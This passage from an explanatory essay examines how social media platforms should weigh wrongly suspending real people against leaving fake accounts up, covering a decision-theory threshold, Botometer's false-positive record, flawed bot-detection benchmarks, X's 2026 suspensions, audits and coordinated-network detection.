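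By July 2026 EFF had accepted that automation was permanent. York and McSherry (2026) write in the second part of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that companies should suspend accounts automatically only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". They apply this standard whether or not a person reviews the decisions. EFF also wants software to help human moderators, not replace them, and asks for regular bias audits, especially in languages with little training data.

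EFF's test applies to the process as a whole, so it would allow statistical evidence if the process were accurate enough. The test doesn't specify how accurate it must be, and overall accuracy can be misleading. The invented classifier was right about 971 of 1,000 accounts, yet almost a third of those it flagged were genuine. To protect users from wrongful suspension, a platform needs high confidence in its precision.

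In 2018 ARTICLE 19, a London-based free-expression organisation, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, with EFF and other groups. Techdirt's *Rights Groups Demand Facebook Set Up Real Due Process Around Content Moderation* sets out their demands, which include a detailed explanation of each removal and an appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. The demands leave open how sure the company must be before a removal.

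In January 2025, Zuckerberg moved towards leaving more posts up. He announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed content (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). He was not speaking about fake accounts.

### When leaving accounts up silences people

Supporters of precaution can reply that people are also silenced when platforms do nothing, as Wu's examples of flooding and harassment suggest. Lamo and Calo accept that bots can hijack a hashtag by filling it with nonsense or abuse. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, they suggest that governments might do better to hold platforms accountable for doing too little about such problems than to require every bot to identify itself.

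The philosopher Larry Laudan makes a similar argument about courts in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008). He thinks it short-sighted to look only at the rate of false convictions. He would compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone a court wrongly acquitted. A social media user could make the same comparison between the risk of being suspended by mistake and the risk of being driven away by fake accounts, since they lose their audience and contacts either way.

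This refutes any version of inclusion that counts only removals as harm, but it does not show that suspicion is enough to justify removal. Lamo and Calo observe that many of the harms from bots occur at scale, as when thousands of them make a politician look popular. One more doubtful account adds little to that harm, while a mistaken suspension falls entirely on one person. The case for inclusion is therefore strongest for an isolated, doubtful account. It is weaker for a large network, which can do more harm and is likely to leave more evidence, such as shared devices.

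Harassment is different, because a single account can do serious damage to its target. But the platform can suspend the account for the abuse itself, without deciding whether it is fake.

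## The case for weighing the two errors

A third position is that a platform should weigh the harm of leaving fake accounts up against the harm of removing real people's accounts. The platform would estimate how likely an account is to be fake and how much harm each mistake would do, then remove the account if the expected harm of removing it is lower than that of leaving it up.

### Choosing which errors to make

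*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a law review article, opens with Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to stop people exploiting the pandemic. Facebook's software hampered volunteers sewing masks for medical staff, while scammers' advertisements kept running. No way of enforcing the ban would have avoided both mistakes, so Douek thinks the useful question is which one Facebook should have risked more often.

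Her reason is the scale of content moderation. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or over 2.4 billion including fake accounts and spam. Even if 99.9% of those 2.4 billion decisions were right, 2.4 million would be wrong. Better software would reduce the number of errors but not eliminate them.

Legal systems make the same kind of choice when they set burdens of proof or limit what they spend on a case. American free-speech law errs almost entirely on the side of protecting speech. Douek thinks platforms can't do that, because spam and abuse would swamp them. She points to the spam filter as a compromise that people have come to accept. Filters still block legitimate email, as early critics feared, but few people would now give them up. Suspension is a harder case because a suspended user depends on the platform to restore the account, whereas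 anyone can look in a spam folder.

Companies already choose between the two errors in private. According to Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, the company tests proposed rules on samples before applying them, as X does. Cloudflare, an internet services company, discussed such a choice publicly in 2019. Its software compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse, and Cloudflare had to decide how close a match should trigger an alert. A looser threshold was not clearly better even for this material, because false alarms could overwhelm investigators. Cloudflare let each website set its own threshold.

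Douek wants platforms to state their error rates openly, defend them and give users a reliable way to get mistakes corrected. Otherwise the claim that errors are inevitable becomes an excuse. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's page that called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all reports about events that day. This suggests a fault in the system, which nobody could have seen from the single case. Companies choose a threshold before any individual case arises. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, adds that lawmakers should look at decisions made at that earlier stage, and that correcting errors one at a time is not enough.

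### The human rights test

To justify such choices, Douek recommends proportionality, a method that courts in much of the world use when a right conflicts with other interests. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how it applies to freedom of expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, written as the UN's expert on free expression, urges social media companies to follow the same standards. A restriction must meet four conditions:

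- Legality: a public rule sets out the restriction, precisely enough for people to adjust their conduct to it.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- Necessity: it is the "least intrusive instrument" that could achieve the aim.
- Proportionality: the burden it imposes is in proportion to the interest it protects.

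A ban on deceptive identities could meet the first condition even if the platform keeps its classifier secret, as long as the published rule defines the offence and the classifier's score is used only as evidence of it. Protecting voters from organised deception is plausibly a legitimate aim, because the Committee counts the right to vote among the rights of others. Pleasing advertisers is not on the list of legitimate aims. Douek notes that platforms have their own business interests, and that how much those should count is an open question.

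On necessity, Kaye compares a requirement to use real names, which has exposed activists to physical danger, with a narrow rule against deceptive impersonation. The narrow rule may protect other users with less harm to people who need a pseudonym.

Only the fourth condition involves weighing the two errors. A suspension might prevent more harm than it causes and still fail the necessity test if a phone check would have worked as well.

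The Covenant binds governments. Kaye extends its standards to companies through UN principles that are voluntary, though he argues that the companies' role in public life is a strong reason to adopt them. A platform that adopted them would find it hard to justify removing accounts by score. The Committee requires a government to show the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and the need for the particular action it took, and a score of 0.92 doesn't show either.

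Douek accepts that nobody can carry out a full proportionality analysis for each of millions of decisions. She proposes that platforms justify their rules at a more general level, and suggests that this suits coordinated inauthentic behaviour better than hate speech, which depends more on local context. An appeal could then supply the reasons for an individual decision. This is workable, but it protects users less than the Committee's test does, because the platform acts first and gives individual reasons only to those who appeal.

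### Deriving the threshold

Douek declines to propose a mathematical formula for balancing interests, but decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, has a simple one for choosing between two errors. Let p be the probability that an account is fake, C_FP the harm from a false positive (removing a genuine account) and C_FN the harm from a false negative (leaving a fake one up).

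If the platform removes the account, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the account up, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the platform should remove any account that is more likely fake than not. If removing a real person is ten times as bad as leaving a fake account up, the probability that the account is fake must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. If leaving the fake up is four times as bad, the probability need only exceed 0.2. These ratios compare the harm of single mistakes, whereas Blackstone's ratio compares how many mistakes of each kind occur. Much of the dispute between precaution and inclusion is then about how bad each mistake is.

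C_FN should include only the harm that removal would prevent. If an operator can replace a lost account within minutes, removing it achieves little, however harmful the account is. C_FP likewise depends on what happens after a wrongful removal. A platform that restores genuine accounts within an hour can justify a lower threshold than one that ignores appeals.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 200,000 (2%) are fake and 9.8 million are genuine. The platform can set its classifier to a loose threshold, which catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts, or to a strict one, which catches 60% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.05% of genuine accounts. All the figures are invented.

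| | Fakes removed | People removed | Share of removals that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 180,000 | 98,000 | 65% |
| Strict threshold | 120,000 | 4,900 | 96% |
| Accounts between the two thresholds | 60,000 | 93,100 | 39% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the strict threshold is better than the loose one. Both would remove the same 124,900 accounts, so the choice affects only the 153,100 accounts in the last row, and most of those belong to real people. The 65% for the loose threshold is above the required 50%, but it is an average over all 278,000 removals, including those the strict threshold would also make.

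The platform removes 60,000 more fake accounts if it moves from the strict threshold to the loose one, but it also removes 93,100 more real people's accounts. The move is worthwhile only if leaving a fake account up is more than 1.55 times as bad as removing a real person's account (93,100 divided by 60,000).

The average precision of 65% only helps to compare the loose threshold with removing nobody. If the two errors are equally bad, the loose threshold is better, because it leads to 118,000 mistakes (98,000 people removed and 20,000 fakes missed) and removing nobody leads to 200,000. The strict threshold leads to 84,900. If removing a person is ten times as bad as missing a fake, the loose threshold does about five times as much harm as removing nobody.

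Among the 153,100 accounts, those that score just below the strict threshold are probably fake more often than those just above the loose one, so a threshold between the two might be better than either. Similarly, although 96% of the accounts above the strict threshold are fake, the lowest-scoring of them may fall short of a 91% requirement. To set a threshold well, a platform needs to examine a sample of accounts that score close to it. If a company publishes only an overall precision figure, outsiders can't check whether its threshold is set well.

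### What cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 imply

Researchers who study bots also have to choose a threshold for scores that usually run from 0 to 1. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that many studies use 0.5 or 0.7. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would imply that mistaking a person for a bot is as bad as missing a bot, and a threshold of 0.7 would imply that it is about 2.3 times as bad (0.7 divided by 0.3).

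Those ratios may be reasonable in research, where a mistake distorts a count of bots and nobody loses an account. A platform that suspended accounts at a threshold of 0.5 would treat wrongly removing a person's account as no worse than leaving one bot active. Ng and colleagues found that researchers sometimes use different thresholds for the same detector, depending on the purpose.

A score is also not a true probability unless the detector is calibrated, which means that about 70% of accounts scoring 0.7 turn out to be bots. A detector that is calibrated on its training accounts can still be badly wrong on a real platform. Suppose half of the training accounts were bots. A score of 0.7 then means that the evidence raised the odds that the account is a bot from even to 7 to 3. On a platform where only 2% of accounts are bots, the odds start at 2 to 98, and the same evidence raises them to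 about 1 to 21, a probability of under 5%. An account would need to score about 0.99 before the probability reached 70%. This calculation assumes that bots behave on the platform as they did in the training data, and that people do too, which may also be false.

Ng and colleagues add that each score has its own margin of error, which is lost when a program converts the score to "bot" or "human". An account that scores 0.72, give or take 0.1, gets the same label as one that scores 0.99. Platforms could run a second test on borderline cases. *Identification of False Positives Within Social Media Integrity Enforcement* (2024), a technical disclosure, describes one such test, a model that estimates whether the first score is a false alarm.

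The p in the formula must be the probability that the account breaks the rule the platform is enforcing, and even a well-calibrated bot score may not measure that. The prayer app would correctly score near 1, although it deceives nobody.

### Costs that are hard to compare or unknown

The formula requires a ratio between two very different harms, and critics of balancing doubt that such a ratio exists. In a 1988 case, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared weighing unlike interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. A person's lost photographs and a slightly distorted election debate, for example, have no obvious common unit.

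Douek thinks the objection is overstated and that the alternatives are no more certain. A judge or company that sorts speech into permitted and forbidden categories still weighs interests when drawing the categories, only less visibly. Extreme cases also suggest that some comparison is possible. Hardly anyone would remove a thousand real people to catch one fake follower, or refuse to inconvenience one person for an hour if that stopped a thousand fake accounts from harassing someone. But such cases give a platform only a rough range. Any threshold implies some ratio between the harms of the two errors, though that ratio may not be reasonable.

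A rough range can still settle many cases. Suppose everyone involved agrees that removing a person is between one and ten times as bad as leaving a fake account up. Their thresholds would then lie between a 0.5 and a 0.91 probability that an account is fake, and they would disagree only about accounts in that range. They would all remove an account at 0.95 and leave one at 0.3. In the worked example, they would all prefer the strict threshold to the loose one, because only 39% of the accounts between the two are fake.

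Someone who believes that fake accounts can swing elections may reject that range, and no calculation will change their mind without evidence about how much harm fake accounts do. The harm from a wrongful suspension also varies between users. A shopkeeper might lose their income, while a new user might lose almost nothing. A platform could therefore require stronger evidence before suspending established accounts, but newcomers would then suffer more of the mistakes, and some of them are dissidents who opened a new account for their safety.

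Douek also doubts that platforms have the competence or standing to judge these costs. She still thinks they must do it, because governments can't make decisions at the speed and scale required and shouldn't control the details of what people may say.

### Whether rights can be traded

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person has a right only if a collective goal is not enough to justify overriding it. If a platform may silence an innocent person whenever the total benefit is large enough, that person seems to have no right to speak there. Adding up harms and benefits across people makes this worse, because a tiny improvement for each of a million readers could outweigh the loss of one person's livelihood.

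Douek replies that platforms already balance speech against other interests, so refusing to admit it only hides the choice. She adds that proportionality doesn't fix the weights, so a decision-maker can still presume that freedom of expression outweighs the reasons for restricting it. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure also protects speakers, since it favours labels or reduced circulation over removal. She expects fixed rules and case-by-case balancing to converge, as rules acquire exceptions and balancing settles into rules.

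The first reply shows only that balancing is common. The others show that balancing can protect speech well, but not that it necessarily does, because a platform that gave little weight to expression could follow the same steps and suspend people freely.

Dworkin's objection has a more direct answer. Any system that removes accounts on less than perfect evidence will sometimes remove a real person, so an absolute right never to be wrongly removed would forbid almost all removal. Supporters of inclusion don't want that, but they can reasonably claim a right not to face more than a certain risk of wrongful removal. A platform could respect that right by setting a minimum, for example never permanently suspending an account unless the probability that it is fake exceeds 0.95, and using the formula only to decide whether to require a higher probability. This limits how far benefits to others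 can count against one person, though someone must still use judgement to choose the minimum.

### Networks, and operators who adapt

The formula assigns each account a fixed amount of harm, but accounts in a network do harm together, so the benefit of removing one depends on how many others are removed. Suppose an operator has 1,000 fake accounts and needs 500 to make a slogan look popular. Removing 400 may change nothing, but removing another 200 might end the deception.

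Account-by-account enforcement can also miss how a network divides work among its accounts. In *The Rise of Social Botnets*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in experiments that Twitter suspended accounts that originated spam but left up those that only repeated it. An operator could therefore lose one account and keep the rest of the network. The researchers proposed that the platform keep a running score for every account that repeats spam and suspend the account once its score passes a threshold.

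A platform can deal with the problem by applying the formula to the whole group. Then p is the probability that the group is a deceptive network, C_FN is the harm the network would do, and C_FP is the harm of removing everyone in it if they are genuine. Both harms grow with the size of the group, so this doesn't automatically favour removal. If the platform removes 1,000 accounts that belong to real campaigners, it has silenced one side of a debate, which may be worse than 1,000 unconnected mistakes. Some groups also mix fake accounts with real people, as the network behind The BL did, so no single decision is right for every account.

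Operators of fake accounts also respond to the threshold. When a platform lowers it, they can change their accounts' behaviour to score below the new level, while genuine users don't know they are under suspicion and so don't adjust. Suppose that half of the 60,000 extra fakes in the worked example escape this way. The platform would still remove 93,100 more people but only 30,000 more fakes, so the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if leaving up a fake were more than 3.1 times as bad as removing a person. A platform that relies on last year's error rates will therefore tend to overestimate what a low threshold achieves. However, a low threshold also makes fake accounts more expensive to run, which may discourage some operators from creating them. A platform can account for both effects by measuring its errors again each time it changes the threshold.

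Douek's call for openness is harder to follow when operators adapt to what a platform reveals. Ng and colleagues suggest that platforms explain their detectors through aggregate results and avoid revealing which features of an account matter most. A platform could publish its error rates near the threshold, and the relative weight it gave the two errors when setting that threshold, without telling operators which signals to hide. Douek would have independent auditors check the figures.

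## How often detectors mistake people for bots

To weigh the two errors, a platform has to know how often it makes each one. Most published measurements come from outside researchers who tested their own detectors on Twitter before it ended free access to its data in 2023. Those results are out of date because the bots, the detectors and the platform have all changed. But they are still useful for understanding how a detector that looks accurate in tests can flag large numbers of real people, and platforms' own systems may go wrong for the same reasons.

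### Botometer

The best-known detector is Botometer, a free service that Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media has run since 2014. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) describes how it worked. A user entered the name of a Twitter account, and the program collected the account's recent activity and contacts and calculated about a thousand features from them, such as the timing of posts and the emotional tone of the wording. A classifier trained on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" turned the features into a score from 0 to 1. Any account that software ran wholly or partly counted as a bot, so the score measured automation and did not measure deception.

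Between September 2020 and June 2023, Botometer received queries about 99 million different accounts. It stopped working in mid-2023, after Twitter tightened access to its data, and returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies only past scores.

Botometer's makers reported an AUC of about 0.94, which means that a bot picked at random from the test accounts would score higher than a randomly picked human about 94% of the time. The figure doesn't depend on how common bots are, so it can't show what share of flagged accounts are really bots. The makers warned that it overstated future performance, because they had trained the program on old accounts.

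Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, checked the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They chose accounts that should have been easy to classify. Many of the humans were members of the US Congress or the German parliament, and many of the bots stated in their profiles that they were bots. The rest came from Botometer's training data. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 overall, and lower for the German politicians than for the American ones.

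They then calculated how Botometer would perform on a platform where 15% of accounts were bots, using a threshold of 0.76 taken from an earlier study of German politics. Precision was 59% and the detection rate only 20%. Out of 100,000 accounts, Botometer would catch 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and wrongly flag about 2,100 of the 85,000 people, a false positive rate of about 2.5%. If only 5% of accounts were bots and the same rates held, it would flag 1,000 bots and 2,300 people, and precision would fall to 30%.

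The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Whether a platform suspended these accounts based on a single day's score would have depended on the day it chose.

### The people behind the flagged accounts

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, looked up the accounts that researchers had counted as bots. They were searching for "social bots", which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.

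A German study estimated that 9.9% of political parties' Twitter followers were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer scored 52% of about 522,000 followers above it. They inspected every 2,500th account above the threshold, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet. They found that any new account that posted once received a score close to the maximum. Accounts that had been silent for months or years often scored highly too.

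Next they examined a study of posts about vaccines, in which Botometer had flagged 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts at a threshold of 0.5. They selected 132 of the flagged accounts, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 belonged to people and showed no sign of automation. Their owners included a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some harmless automation, such as a feed of job openings. If those five count as bots, precision was about 4%, or 12% if all 11 deleted accounts were bots too.

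Yet Botometer had wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the accounts it scored in that study. Its precision was so poor because hardly any of those accounts were bots. Two other research teams checked Botometer's results by hand and found similarly poor precision. One inspected 500 people in a debate about face masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found that only one was automated.

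Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best estimate of the number of social bots following the German parties was zero, but a sample of 109 accounts can't establish that. If 3% of the flagged accounts had been bots, or about 8,000 accounts, a random sample of 109 would still have had about a 1 in 28 chance of containing none. The inspectors also knew that Botometer had flagged every account, and they already distrusted Botometer. A bot that imitated a person well might have passed their inspection.

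### The defence of bot detection

Two of Botometer's makers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, and other researchers replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), accusing Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the definition of a bot to suit their case. Botometer counts a partly automated account as a bot, but Gallwitz and Kreil labelled some accounts human even though an app posted their tweets. They also left out suspended accounts, which were more likely than others to be bots. They had tested Botometer on members of Congress and Nobel laureates, whose accounts are often run by staff using special software.

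Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged party followers, but a sample's reliability depends on its size and how it was drawn, and hardly at all on the fraction of the list it covers. The point about politicians' staff is reasonable in principle, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer flagged in their own test and found possible automation in only one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

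The dispute over how to define a bot matters less for suspensions than for research. A hospital doctor who schedules tweets through a commercial service is not deceiving anyone, whether or not the account counts as a bot.

Botometer's defenders also say that researchers misused the scores. The service's website carried a warning against picking an arbitrary threshold and treating every account above it as a bot. In a 2022 article republished by Inforrm, a media law blog, Yang and Menczer wrote that wherever one draws the line between authentic and inauthentic accounts, "mistakes are inevitable". This is a fair defence of a tool meant to inform people's judgement, but a platform that suspends accounts automatically can't rely on the same defence, because it has to set a threshold.

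Cresci and colleagues add that bot research has had successes. Platforms have removed malicious accounts that researchers identified, and have independently removed others that researchers had also flagged. Elmas similarly found that accounts that drew suspicion from many Botometer users had higher scores and were more likely to be suspended. This agreement suggests that the detectors identify some accounts correctly. But a researcher's detector and a platform's may make the same mistakes, for instance if both treat infrequent posting as suspicious, so a suspension doesn't prove that the researcher was right.

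The two sides agree more about the general state of the field than their language suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that no single detector can find every kind of bot.

### Why near-perfect test scores can mislead

Many published detectors have been almost perfect in tests, which is odd if detection is so hard. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came across the problem by accident while working on a different project. They needed to separate bots from people, ran an ordinary program on a public dataset and got 99% accuracy at once, according to Walsh in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, an article from MIT's business school. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," said Zachary Schutzman, one of the researchers.

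*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) explains how a detector can score well in tests without learning to tell people from bots. Researchers train and test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of accounts already labelled as bots or humans. On one of the most widely used benchmarks, a complex neural network was almost perfect, but a single yes-or-no question was 98% accurate. One question that worked was whether the account had used the word "earthquake", because the benchmark's human accounts came from a project about natural disasters and had all tweeted about earthquakes. A program trained on this benchmark could learn to recognise that project's participants rather than people in general.

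Other benchmarks had similar flaws. In one from 2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best detector. The benchmark's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In another, an account's creation date was an important clue, probably because the researchers had collected spam accounts over a few months and such accounts rarely lasted long.

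To see whether detectors learned anything more general, Hays and colleagues trained a program on all but one of their benchmarks and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots correctly flagged and the share of humans correctly left alone. Guessing gives 0.5. On seven of ten benchmarks, the program scored between 0.52 and 0.62. A detector that scores 0.55 might flag 55% of bots and 45% of people. The program scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on the other three, but those shared data with the training benchmarks or came from researchers who had used similar methods.

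These tests also have limits. The program used only a few basic facts about each account, such as its numbers of followers and tweets, whereas Botometer used about a thousand. Cresci and colleagues object that comparing a general detector with a simple rule fitted to one dataset is unfair. They also argue that no benchmark can cover all bots, because whoever creates a group of bots gives them features in common, and nobody knows the features of the groups that remain hidden. This explains well why benchmarks are biased, but it also supports the MIT group's main point, that a high score on known bots is weak evidence about unknown ones.

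Platforms have private signals that these researchers lacked, and they can test a detector on their own users. But they can make the same mistake if they train a classifier on accounts they have suspended. If earlier software wrongly suspended people who seldom posted, the new classifier will learn to label such people as fake. It will also score well in a test that treats the old suspensions as correct.

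### X's suspensions in March and April 2026

The twelve-hour fault in X's spam filter in March 2026 was a different kind of mistake, because a single faulty rule can catch many people at once. An error rate measured in February could not have predicted it, and it might not be noticeable in an average for the whole year.

Such mistakes can also lead to further suspensions that look correct. *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026), a post on the same developer's blog that reported on X's restorations, advised suspended users not to open a new account. X forbids people to evade a suspension this way and may also suspend other accounts it links to the same person. A user who is wrongly suspended and opens another account has therefore broken a real rule. X could count the second suspension as a success, although it would not have happened without the first.

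On April 9, Nikita Bier said that X was identifying and suspending 208 bots a minute, or about 300,000 a day. X reported 282.6 million suspensions to MPs for the year to September 2025, an average daily rate more than twice as high. Bier probably counted a narrower group of accounts, perhaps leaving out those that X stops soon after they are created.

People soon complained that X had suspended their private second accounts. WIRED's *X’s Big Bot Purge Wiped Out a Lot of People’s Secret Porn Feeds* describes Justin Diego, a celebrity news influencer who had used a secret account since 2024 to bookmark and like pornography, but never to post. Tom Zohar, an actor, lost a collection built over years, and the article's author lost an account opened in 2021. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported similar complaints from people who barely posted or kept their accounts private.

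An account that likes hundreds of posts and writes none can look like one created to inflate other accounts' popularity. According to WIRED, this is probably why X's software flagged such accounts. Botometer also gave high bot scores to people who seldom posted, and the difficulty may be the same, since a quiet account gives little evidence that a person runs it. A secret account may hide its owner's name, but that alone doesn't deceive anyone about whether a person runs it.

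These reports show that X suspended some real people, but not how many. People who lose an account by mistake have a reason to complain publicly, while the owner of a bot farm may keep quiet or pretend to be a victim. If 1% of the 300,000 daily suspensions were wrong, X would be removing 3,000 people a day, or 30,000 if 10% were wrong. X did not respond when WIRED asked about the purge.

### What the companies' error rates leave out

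The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. This is useful, but an overall figure may be a poor guide to how accurately platforms suspend accounts. For example, accurate nudity detection could raise Meta's overall precision even if its fake-account classifier did much worse.

The reported error rate also depends on what a company counts as an error. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 accounts, of which 10,000 are genuine. If a fifth of the genuine users appeal and half of them succeed, the platform will reverse 1,000 suspensions. If it counts only reversals as errors, it will report an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%. The reported figure leaves out genuine users who don't notice the suspension, give up or lose their appeal.

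A company could also report high precision by suspending only the most obvious fakes, so outsiders would need the same classifier's detection rate over the same period too.

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. Cresci and colleagues say that TikTok, Meta and Google have started programmes to do this, but that the programmes offer much less than researchers used to have and that the companies' review of applications is strict and opaque.

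### Accounts run by language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make it easier to write varied, lifelike posts for fake accounts. Elmas observes that they have cut the cost of producing convincing bot accounts to almost nothing. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues report that AI-powered bots evade current detectors. Language models have improved greatly since then. According to Social Media Today, Bier has warned that AI will make bots harder and harder to detect.

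Platforms still catch some chatbot accounts. X removed 42,000 in July, according to The News International, but that count doesn't show how many similar accounts escaped detection or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

When fake accounts become more lifelike, a detector can both flag more people wrongly and miss more fakes. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fake. In the example, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and better imitation moves the average fake's score from three standard deviations away from the average person's to two.

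| | Fakes caught (of 50) | People flagged (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes improve | 42 | 22 | 66% |
| After, with the same threshold | 25 | 22 | 53% |
| After, with a slightly lower threshold | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| After, with a threshold low enough to catch 42 again | 42 | 151 | 22% |

If the platform keeps its old threshold, it flags no more people than before but misses 25 fakes instead of 8. To catch as many fakes as it used to, it must flag about seven times as many people. With the compromise in the third row, it misses 15 fakes and flags 63 people, both more than at the start.

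Easily made fake accounts may also become more numerous. That would raise precision, but the platform would still flag the 22 people in the first row.

Many genuine users now use language models to draft, translate or tidy up their posts, so signs of AI in the text are poor evidence that no real person runs the account. Some researchers therefore look at an account's history, which Elmas notes is harder to fake than the content of its posts. This might protect someone who has used a platform for ten years, but it protects newcomers less. Operators of fake accounts can also prepare for it by storing accounts until they look old, as Meta believes the makers of the accounts from Pakistan were doing.

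### How an audit could measure the errors

An independent audit could replace much of this guesswork. The auditors would draw a random sample of the accounts a platform had removed, including those whose owners never appealed. They would also need a random sample of the accounts it had left alone to estimate how many fakes it misses. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend sampling separately from groups that differ, such as speakers of different languages, so that a good average doesn't hide a bad result for one group. The auditors should also sample accounts close to the threshold.

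The reviewers should not know which accounts the platform removed or what scores it gave them. Otherwise they may defer to the software, or set out to prove it wrong. Politics can also affect their judgement. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with the opinions it posts. Cresci and colleagues recommend that several people label each account independently, using a published definition. This would make such bias easier to detect.

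For suspensions, that definition would have to be the platform's own rule. Reviewers who asked only whether an account was automated would count the job feed's removal as correct. Reviewers would also need the private signals the platform used, because the public page of a well-run fake account may look just like a real person's.

The sample does not have to be enormous. If auditors examined 1,000 removed accounts and found that 50 were genuine, the true share would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. At 300,000 suspensions a day, roughly 11,000 to 20,000 people would be wrongly suspended each day.

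Some accounts would remain doubtful even after careful review, and more will as language models improve. The auditors could ask the owners to come forward, but a frightened dissident might ignore the request just as a bot operator would. The auditors could then calculate the error rate twice, first treating every unresolved account as fake and then treating every one as genuine. A range of 3% to 5% would give the platform a usable estimate, but a range of 3% to 40% would be too wide to show whether its suspensions were accurate.

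## Whether acting together is a sign of deception

A detector that examines one account at a time can miss a network whose members all look ordinary, so platforms and researchers also look for accounts that behave too much alike. One person changing their username is unremarkable, for example, but a group of accounts that repeatedly take on each other's old usernames is hard to explain by chance. Similar behavior can show that accounts are working together, but it does not by itself show deception, because campaigners, fans and religious communities also work together.

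### How software finds coordinated accounts

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a method that later studies have adopted. They assume that genuine users are fairly independent of one another, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. The method has four steps:

1. Link each account to the things it shares, such as images, hashtags or retweets. Researchers leave out accounts that have shared too little to judge.
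2. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is. One measure divides the number of items both accounts shared by the number that either shared. If two accounts each posted five images and four were the same, they posted six different images between them, and their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If they had only one image in common, it would be 1/9, or 0.11. Other measures give less weight to popular items, since many people share a famous photograph.
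3. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
4. Read off the clusters. Accounts that are still connected, directly or through other accounts, form a group.

The third step is to set a threshold. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 1% of links when they compared images and the top 0.5% when they compared retweets.

A percentage cut-off always leaves some links, even if no accounts are working together. If every pair among 1,000 accounts overlaps slightly, there are 499,500 links, and the top 1% is about 5,000 of them. As a remedy for future work, Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling the data at random and keeping only links too strong to arise that way.

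The method found very different kinds of groups. Some accounts promoted cryptocurrencies in what looked like a scheme to inflate the price and then sell. In tweets about the 2018 US elections, the largest group on one day was 404 accounts that had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence.

When Pacheco and colleagues checked their results by hand, they counted a flag as correct if the account really was coordinated. They did not test whether the account was deceiving anyone, and they state that the method does not show intent or authenticity. A platform that used their precision figures to justify suspensions would be relying on figures that measure only how well the method detects coordination.

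### Eleven groups in the Israel-Hamas war

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 4.5 million tweets about the war from 1.5 million accounts, mostly posted between October and December 2023. They compared the accounts' retweets, wording, hashtags, links and images. They kept only the top 0.001% of links between accounts and ignored clusters of fewer than six accounts, which left 11 groups totalling 541 accounts.

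To see what these groups were spreading, the researchers examined the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. Twelve were misleading, and all twelve circulated in just three groups:

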